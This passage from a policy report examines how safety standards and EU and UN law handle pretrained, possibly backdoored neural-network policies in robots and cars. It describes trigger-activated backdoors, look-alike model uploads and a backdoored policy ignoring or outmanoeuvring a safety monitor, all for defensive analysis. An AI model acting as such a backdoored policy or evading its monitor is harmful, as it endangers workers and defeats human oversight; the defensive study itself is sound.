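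Qualifying the policy as a software component runs into a technical problem with coverage, the share of the code that tests have run. In ordinary software, a hidden branch that no test has reached shows up as a gap in coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. The switch neurons in InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack described earlier, would not show up as a gap because the computer runs the same multiplications whether the switch is on or off.

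The rules for tools are more useful against accidents than against attackers. They require the most evidence for a tool that could introduce an error into the product without its users noticing, and a training simulator may well be such a tool. But an integrator can build confidence in a tool by testing it or by citing years of trouble-free use. Neither may expose a malicious simulator like the one in the Daze attack, which behaves normally until it inserts a trigger.

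### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262 contains little about machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of that gap. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses from parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address performance limits.

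The document applies to any AI method in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it covers reinforcement learning in principle. Its table of contents lists a detailed section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, but no equivalent for reinforcement learning. It also lists a long clause on datasets, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the integrator would have to work out similar requirements for the simulated physics and the reward function.

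No heading in the contents list mentions pretrained or purchased models, though individual clauses may deal with them. One clause covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, and another covers retraining and reapproval once vehicles are on the road.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how an integrator might handle reused weights, using the example of a network that finds road signs in camera images. Engineers use the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles, along with other assumptions about the vehicle, to derive a requirement that the network correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it. They then translate the safety requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, which the network must also reach in rain, fog and glare.

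To save time and computing, the developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by saying that the two vehicles encounter scenes similar enough that the old weights are already close to the ones needed. The new dataset has roughly 52,000 images, and the developers keep a fifth of them for internal testing. They check that the data is relevant, accurately labelled, balanced and complete. For example, they remove German signs that don't exist on British roads. Hawkins doesn't describe any such checks on the data used to train the truck's network, or ask who had access to its weights.

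This is a reasonable way to deal with performance, which is all the example is meant to cover. It would be weak protection against tampering, because a backdoor in the truck's weights might survive the new training, as INFUSE's backdoor did in VLAs.

ISO/PAS 8800 contains a requirement that could apply to backdoors. Hawkins reports that verification has to provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, and an integrator would regard a backdoor as one. But the recommended methods for choosing test cases are analysing the requirements, grouping similar inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. Of these, only guessing is likely to lead to a test that includes a trigger such as a blue mug, and only if a tester thinks of it.

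ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera-based system can't recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It applies to functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings. ISO says it does not cover, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It would cover a driving policy, regardless of who trained the policy or how. Engineers following the standard look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, which is similar to searching for a trigger. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a search designed to meet it would not have to consider an attacker.

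ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part version. Full international standards are at an early stage. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set requirements for all AI methods. Later parts will refine the requirements for particular methods. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning will get its own part.

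### Safety cases under UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case and lists the topics it must address. These include machine learning and off-the-shelf components, so a developer can't ignore a downloaded policy just because someone else made it. The standard, whose third edition came out in 2023, leaves the choice of engineering methods largely to the developer and doesn't require a particular learning method. This flexibility suits pretrained policies, but the result depends heavily on how hard the assessor presses for evidence.

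AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a free method published by the University of York in 2021. Developers use it to build the machine-learning part of a safety case in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Hawkins, who helped write AMLAS, uses much the same sequence in the road-sign example. A developer that starts from someone else's weights can complete most of the stages for its own fine-tuning, but can't reconstruct the original model's data and training records.

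AMLAS was written for supervised learning. In 2025, York researchers proposed a version for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, and illustrated it with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. Both are guidance, so nobody has to follow them unless a contract or regulator requires it.

### TR 5469 and its successor

Robots fall outside the car standards. The closest general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems of any kind. According to its final draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), established safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report covers AI that performs a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI.

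TR 5469 classifies AI by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes what the AI does. At level A1, it can make automatic decisions within a safety-related system. At level C, it has no safety function but could affect one indirectly, and at level D, separation prevents it from doing so. The technology class describes how well existing safety standards fit. They are sufficient for class I and need additional methods for class II, while no known method satisfies them for class III. A walking policy with thousands of trained weights is clearly not in class I.

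An integrator can't do much about the technology class of a downloaded policy, but it can change the usage level by redesigning the robot, so the classification helps it decide where third-party weights belong. The draft also has sections on malicious inputs and on protecting a model's data and parameters, but its contents list has no separate heading for a model's origin.

ISO/IEC published the finished report in January 2024. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, but its planned successor, the TS 22440 series, will. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. According to the British standards body BSI, part 3 will apply to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and will include details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats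 affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period ended in April 2026.

### ISO 10218 for industrial robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots and the workplaces that use them. Safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits must each reach a stated level of reliability. The standard doesn't set separate requirements for learned policies, so a robot arm could use a downloaded VLA to choose its movements if the safety functions work whatever the VLA does. The 2025 edition also added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

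The standard defines an industrial robot as a manipulator, so it doesn't cover a four-legged robot without an arm. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, but had not published it by the end of 2025. The maker of a walking robot would probably have to combine IEC 61508 with parts of other standards. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of ISO/PAS 8800's technical content is also useful outside the car industry. That seems right for the specification's advice on safety arguments, but less so for advice that assumes a labelled dataset.

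### Aviation

Aircraft regulators ask for more information about a model's history than any of the documents above require. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers following guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, should trace each version of a model from the collection of raw data through training to the installed file. A developer that relies on the training process as evidence of safety must also qualify the training software. EASA prefers to focus on the finished model, which the developer freezes and tests on independent data. Converting the model for the aircraft's computer must not make the model worse.

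An integrator could test a downloaded checkpoint as thoroughly as EASA asks and still be unable to trace the data it was trained on. The publisher would have to supply most of that history.

The same guidance initially limits machine learning to supervised training that ends before the system goes into use. It also excludes functions at design assurance levels A and B, where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. A formal rule proposal is further along. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and that EASA will add reinforcement learning later. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not published its responses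 by September.

The aviation industry's own standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee, the first issue will cover only supervised learning at level C or below and will exclude information security. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A report on information security has the same target date, and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027. There is therefore no finished industry standard for flight-control policies trained by reinforcement learning.

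The US regulator, the FAA, has worked product by product. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. It still described to the FAA its datasets, how it had collected them, and how it had trained the network. An integrator with only a downloaded checkpoint could not have provided this information.

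| Document | Pretrained models | Reinforcement learning | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | General rules for bought-in components | No specific rules | Published, voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No separate heading | In scope, but detailed requirements are for supervised learning | Published, under revision, voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Treated like any other source of poor performance | No specific rules | Published, voluntary |
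| UL 4600 | The safety case must cover off-the-shelf components | In scope | Published, voluntary |
| TR 5469 | No separate heading | In scope | Published, for information only |
| TS 22440 | Not yet settled | In scope | In development |
| AMLAS | Developer must document the choice of model | Separate proposal | Published, voluntary |
| ISO 10218 | No specific rules | No specific rules | Published, voluntary |
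| EASA guidance | Trace from raw data to installed model | Added in the 2026 draft | Formal rules still a proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Not yet settled | Excluded from the first issue | Draft |

### An inspection robot with a downloaded policy

Suppose a company makes a four-legged robot that reads gauges in a chemical plant, and wants to use a public walking policy. The robot weighs 40 kilograms, shares walkways with workers and climbs open metal stairs. It could walk into or fall on someone, or drop from a platform.

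The safety case would need the following evidence about the policy.

| Evidence | What the publisher typically supplies | What the maker can produce alone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for speed, slopes and payload | Training task and accepted commands | Requirements for its own plant |
| Training record | Sometimes the reward function, settings and code | A new training run, if the code is public |
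| Match between simulator and robot | Sometimes the range of simulated physics | A comparison of simulated and measured movement |
| Fall rate on the plant's floors and stairs | Usually nothing | Trials on its own robot |
| Absence of hidden behaviour | Nothing | Backdoor searches, which give limited assurance |
| Identity of the file | Sometimes a hash or signature | A recorded hash, checked whenever the robot loads the policy |
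| Control of changes | Usually a version history | A frozen version, and new tests after every change |

If the training code is public, the maker should consider training its own policy. Training the Go1's policy took about three hours on one graphics card, which may be less work than justifying someone else's weights. The maker would then have a complete training record but would still depend on a third party's simulator and libraries.

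Trials alone can't justify giving the policy a safety function. Many safety functions in machinery have to reach performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. That limit is for hardware faults, so applying it to a network is only an analogy, but it indicates the scale. By the formula used earlier for test episodes, the maker would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to claim that rate with 95% confidence, which would take twenty robots walking day and night 17 years. Even then, the trials wouldn't show how the policy responds to a trigger that never appeared in them.

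### Moving the safety function to a monitor

The maker can instead add a separate monitor with a certified laser scanner that stops the robot when a person comes too close. The maker then has to prove that the scanner, monitor and stopping mechanism work. The policy still needs to walk well enough to be useful, but an occasional stumble in an empty corridor becomes a reliability and repair-cost problem. Under TR 5469, the policy moves from level A1 to level C, or to level D if the separation is complete.

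Complete separation is hard to achieve on a walking robot. If the monitor stops the robot by sending the policy a speed command of zero, the policy is still part of the safety function, and a backdoored policy could ignore the command. The maker needs a separate controller that can lower the robot to the ground from any point in its stride. It also has to test that controller from awkward positions, since a backdoored policy could put the robot in one just before the monitor takes over.

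The monitor can't prevent every fall either. On level ground, it can keep the robot far enough from people that it wouldn't hit them if it fell. On stairs, the robot could tumble all the way down, so the maker might allow it to climb only when nobody is below. Railings or a map of forbidden areas can keep it from falling off platforms. If the customer insists that robots and workers use the stairs at the same time, safety will depend on how well the policy keeps the robot balanced, and the maker will again need the evidence in the table.

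The maker also has to estimate how often the monitor will need to act. Suppose an ordinary policy walks too close to someone once in 100 hours, and the monitor fails to respond once in 10,000 times. That averages one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a backdoored policy walked at someone every minute, the same monitor would fail about once in 167 hours, assuming each failure is independent. A normal fault analysis would miss this higher rate because it is based on the tested policy's behaviour. The maker should therefore design the monitor as though the policy were always trying to cause harm, or shut the robot down after a few interventions.

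### Whether weights need provenance rules of their own

Some existing rules support the view that an integrator needs no special evidence about the policy if a monitor carries the whole safety function. ISO 26262 lets engineers put a QM component alongside an ASIL D component if they show that it can't interfere with the safety function. Manufacturers use operating systems and entertainment software of unknown quality in this way. It would be odd to demand a full training history for a walking policy that the monitor can always override, especially since even a complete and accurate history doesn't prove that the policy has no backdoors. Such a demand would also rule out many good public policies whose publishers kept poor records.

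The argument depends on the monitor covering every serious hazard, and the stairs example shows how easily one can be left out. Safety engineers also usually use a component's design and past behaviour to estimate how it will fail. Someone who has tampered with the weights can choose when they fail, so the estimate is only as reliable as the integrator's knowledge of who has handled them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component merely because it sits inside a larger system. A well-separated policy can still have a low level, but the integrator has to justify the separation.

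Provenance records also help after an accident. Like the bills of materials described earlier, they let a manufacturer withdraw only the robots that share a suspect base model instead of its whole fleet.

The existing component rules are probably enough for a policy that a tested monitor can override in every hazardous situation. The integrator should still record the file's hash, its source, any known base model and every later change. This takes little work, and most of it is part of ordinary change control. If people's safety depends on the policy, the integrator should also obtain the training record or train the policy itself. None of the published standards described here clearly draws this distinction for pretrained weights, so for now the integrator and its assessor must agree on it case by case.

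## What cybersecurity standards and law require of third-party weights

Functional-safety standards mostly leave deliberate attacks to separate cybersecurity rules. The main cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. It is voluntary and has no rules specific to neural networks, but a manufacturer can apply the standard's threat analysis and risk assessment to any asset, including a policy file.

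### A risk assessment for one policy file

Suppose a carmaker produces a motorway steering policy by fine-tuning a base model from a public hub. Its assessment might go like this:

1. Asset: the policy file. The carmaker wants to protect its integrity, so that nobody changes it without permission.
2. Damage scenario: the car swerves into the next lane at motorway speed. The standard rates harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe. This is severe for safety.
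3. Threat scenario: someone alters the weights so that the policy swerves when a trigger appears.
4. Attack path: the attacker publishes a backdoored copy of the base model under a look-alike name, and a developer downloads it. The backdoor survives fine-tuning, and the attacker later puts the trigger beside a road.
5. Feasibility: the carmaker estimates how hard this path would be.
6. Risk: the carmaker combines feasibility with the severity of the harm.
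7. Treatment: the carmaker avoids the risk by dropping the base model, reduces it, shares it through a contract or insurance, or accepts it and records why.

An annex to the standard offers a points system for the fifth step. Harder attacks score more points. A score of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Another annex gives an example matrix for combining feasibility and harm into a risk value from 1 to 5. The scores below are illustrative.

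| Factor | Attack as described | After someone publishes a tool for it | Base model accepted only from a vetted, contracted supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
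| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 27 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High | Very low |
| Risk value for severe harm | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The result depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. If the assessor thought the attack would take six months instead of one, the time score would rise from 4 to 17 and the total to 31, giving a risk value of 2 before the carmaker had done anything. A six-month estimate is hard to defend because editing a finished policy took minutes in the experiments described earlier. However, none of those experiments planted a backdoor that survived fine-tuning in a driving policy, so an assessor could reasonably argue for more than a month.

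The carmaker also has to rate other paths to the same damage, such as a forged update signed with a stolen key, which vetting the supplier does not address. It would normally base the risk rating on the most feasible path.

### Suppliers and off-the-shelf components

Under Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434, a manufacturer should check that a supplier can develop securely, and agree in writing who does which security work. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, recommends this clause to carmakers in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

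A downloaded checkpoint fits better under the rules for off-the-shelf components, which don't assume an agreement with the supplier. The integrator has to gather the component's security documentation and decide whether the component can meet its security requirements and suits the intended use, and whether the documentation is good enough to work with. If the documentation is inadequate, the integrator has to do the missing work, which would be nearly all of it for a typical downloaded walking policy.

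### UN Regulations 155 and 156

UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, which include the EU's member states but not the United States. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system and obtain a certificate for it, valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and manage supplier-related risks. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. Following ISO/SAE 21434 is a common way to comply, but it is not a legal requirement, because the regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know.

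The regulation's list of threats doesn't mention neural networks, but several entries describe attacks covered in earlier sections:

- Software "engineered to enable an attack" describes a backdoored base model.
- Software that someone manipulates before an otherwise sound update process describes altered weights that the carmaker then signs.
- Falsified configuration parameters for key functions, such as braking, describe a changed action scale.
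- A replay attack that downgrades a control unit's software describes a rollback.

The authority would have grounds to refuse approval to a carmaker that used downloaded weights without considering these threats. But the regulation's rule on managing dependencies refers to "contracted suppliers", which doesn't include someone who uploads a free checkpoint. The general duty to manage supplier-related risks probably still covers the checkpoint.

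According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and they must pass security requirements on to their suppliers. The rules therefore have little direct effect on a project like openpilot, whose users install the driving policy themselves. The car's manufacturer must consider attacks through devices plugged into the diagnostic port, but it doesn't have to assess the weights on an owner's device.

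UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. It defines an update as a package that moves software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. Changing a weights file or an action scale therefore counts as a software update, even if no code changes.

Under Regulation 156, the carmaker must be able to identify every software version in a type-approved system and keep data, such as a hash, to check each version's integrity. It must protect updates against tampering and assess whether each one affects safety or an approved system. If a retrained steering policy changes how an approved system behaves, the carmaker may need to have the approval extended before releasing the policy. These requirements do not oblige the carmaker to search for backdoors in weights it chose itself.

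### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, numbered 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A parallel global technical regulation sets similar rules for countries outside the UN approval system.

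GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel text, which requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and a safety case for the whole driving task. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles after sale and report on them. These duties apply regardless of who trained the network. Monitoring is the most useful addition against backdoors, because a backdoor that testing missed might first show up as an unexplained swerve on the road. The public summaries don't mention pretrained weights or their origin.

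### IEC 62443 for industrial robots

The UN rules don't cover factory robots, whose makers and customers more often use IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them, and sets four security levels according to the kind of threat each is meant to resist. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

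Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 covers how suppliers develop products and requires them to manage the security risks of externally provided components. Part 4-2 requires components to support integrity checks on software, configuration and other information. A robot maker that applied both parts to a downloaded policy would need to assess the policy's source and have the robot check the file's integrity. The series is voluntary, though a plant owner can require it in a purchase contract. Like the vehicle standards, it has no test for hidden behaviour in weights.

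### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act deals with pretrained models more directly. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Their makers must, where appropriate, take measures against attacks on training data and against model poisoning, the article's term for attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". A backdoored base model closely fits this description of model poisoning.

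The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, reworded Article 25(4) of the AI Act in July 2026. The supplier of an AI model used in a high-risk system and the company responsible for that system must now agree in writing what information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine, which under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

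Publishers of free and open-source tools, services, processes and components are exempt from this duty, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption doesn't name ordinary AI models, although the duty now does. A publisher could argue that a walking policy is a component, and that there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption unless it covered other models. That seems the better reading, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

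It is harder to say whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by the computing used to train them and by whether they can generate text, images or video. A VLA that outputs only robot actions may not meet that test, even though the language model it was built from may. The open-source exception wouldn't apply to a model whose licence forbids commercial use, such as Unitree's UnifoLM-VLA-0, because such a licence isn't open source. But that licence also prevents a manufacturer from putting the model in a product.

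This wording has little direct effect on most robots and vehicles. The AI Act lists product laws in two groups, and only a few of its articles apply to high-risk AI in the second group. Articles 15 and 25 are not among them. Cars and aircraft have been in the second group from the start, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, into the second group.

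Articles 15(5) and 25(4) still apply directly to high-risk products in the first group, such as a surgical robot that counts as a medical device, from 2 August 2028. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as safety components used in running a water or power network. A surgical robot whose type was on sale before the 2028 deadline can stay on sale unless its design changes significantly, and replacing the policy that moves its arm could well be such a change.

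### Machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes type-approved motor vehicles and machines built for temporary research use in a laboratory. Its section on protection against corruption requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must record evidence of any change to its software or configuration.

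The word "data" matters because a safetensors file contains no program. If a robot's safety depends on its walking policy, the manufacturer has to protect both the weights and the settings file. If a separate monitor performs the whole safety function, the manufacturer could argue that only the monitor's software is critical. That argument, like the safety case, holds only if the monitor covers every serious hazard.

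If a robot gets its actions from a remote policy server, losing the network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way that could create one.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15. The list of articles to carry over does not include Article 25, so the Commission does not have to give robot makers a similar right to a written agreement with model suppliers. Until the new requirements apply, the general rules on corruption are the main protection.

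Some robots will fall outside the new requirements. The amended AI Act treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A humanoid's walking policy could easily meet that definition, but the robot is high-risk only if product law also requires an outside body to assess it. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for machine learning when a system with "self-evolving" behaviour performs a safety function. Whether a policy with frozen weights counts as self-evolving is debatable.

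The manufacturer is whoever makes the machine, or has it made, and sells it under their own name. Someone who builds a machine for their own use also counts. A buyer who later installs a different policy can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective devices, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A warehouse that installs a downloaded running policy on a robot sold for walking might well have made a substantial modification.

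A publisher of walking policies would rarely count as a manufacturer. Software sold separately can be a safety component, but only if it is designed for a safety function and the machine could work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A walking policy would rarely meet the second condition, because a robot can't walk without one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers most products with software that connect to a device or network, including most robots. It excludes type-approved cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

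Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Obligations of Economic Operators*, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free ones not supplied commercially, don't compromise the product's security. An integrator therefore can't excuse a backdoored policy because it was free to download. The Act doesn't specify how to check a neural network, so due diligence could range from verifying a signature to spending weeks searching for triggers.

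The Act also requires the product to protect stored data, programs and configuration against unauthorised changes, and to report any corruption of them. The manufacturer must draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. It is unclear whether weights belong on that list, because the Act defines software as computer code and a weights file may contain only numbers. Listing the weights anyway would take almost no effort and would avoid a dispute over the definition.

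These duties mostly don't apply to publishers of open weights. The Act covers free and open-source software only when it is supplied commercially, and a component meant for other manufacturers' products counts as commercial only if its original maker monetises it. Charging more for support than it costs to provide can count as monetising, as can using the software as a platform for selling other services. NVIDIA and Unitree give away policies that make their chips and robots more attractive, and the Act doesn't make clear whether that counts as monetising the policies. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects over the long term, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties.

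The Commission may also set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others check open-source software against the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024). Such a programme could help integrators if it covered weights as well as code.

### Whether EU law requires anyone to verify weights

VicOne, a vehicle-security company owned by Trend Micro, states in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical* that neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act explicitly requires verification of model weights. Taken literally, this is correct, since neither law specifically requires a manufacturer to check the hash of a weights file or test the weights for backdoors.

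Article 15(5) of the AI Act mentions attacks on pretrained components, and the Cyber Resilience Act protects the integrity of stored data. If a robot loaded a replaced policy without detecting the change, that would be hard to reconcile with either law. UN Regulation 156, which is binding for new cars in the EU, requires integrity data for the software in approved systems, and its definition of software is broad enough to include weights.

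The gap is bigger for weights that were already malicious when the manufacturer chose them, because integrity checks can't detect the problem. The due diligence requirement and Article 15(5) cover this case in general terms, but neither sets a method or a standard of proof. The available backdoor tests are so unreliable that it is hard to see what a stricter rule could have required.

VicOne also writes that the AI Act classifies many robot deployments as high-risk. The Omnibus has made that classification less important for industrial robots, whose AI requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation.

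### Official guidance

Voluntary guidance is more specific. NIST's attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies tampering with a pretrained model as a supply-chain attack and warns that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. It describes attacks and defences without setting requirements.

The European standards body ETSI publishes a baseline for AI security, EN 304 223. Under it, developers who share model components should publish cryptographic hashes so that others can verify the components. Organisations should record their reasons for using a poorly documented model and run their own evaluations on any released model they plan to use. The standard comes closest to an explicit rule on verifying weights, and it applies to publishers as well as integrators. It is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

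Australia's cybersecurity agency and several partners have issued guidance on AI supply chains that covers poisoned models and files that run hidden code. They recommend trusted sources and integrity checks. US, Australian and other agencies have published a separate document on AI in operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). They advise operators to ask vendors where their AI components come from, and to keep human oversight and a safe fallback, which would still help if a vendor's answers were wrong.

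### Who is responsible

The table shows whom each instrument reaches.

| Instrument | Publisher of open weights | Integrator | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Only through a contract | Carmakers and their suppliers | Voluntary |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | No | Vehicle manufacturer | Binding where countries apply them |
| UN Regulation 185 | No | Manufacturer of the driverless system or vehicle | Adopted in June 2026 |
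| IEC 62443 | Only through a contract | Robot makers, system integrators and plant owners | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Article 25(4) only, and usually exempt | Makers of high-risk systems, except cars, aircraft and machinery | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Rarely | Robot manufacturer, or whoever substantially modifies the robot | Binding from January 2027 |
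| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it monetises the weights, with lighter duties for stewards | Robot manufacturer, but not carmakers | Reporting duties apply now, most others from December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| NIST and joint agency guidance | As advice | As advice | Voluntary |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a robot is liable if a defect in it injures someone. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the injured person by showing that an attacker also contributed to the harm. It would normally need a contract with whoever trained the policy to recover some of the cost from them, and a free download doesn't provide one.
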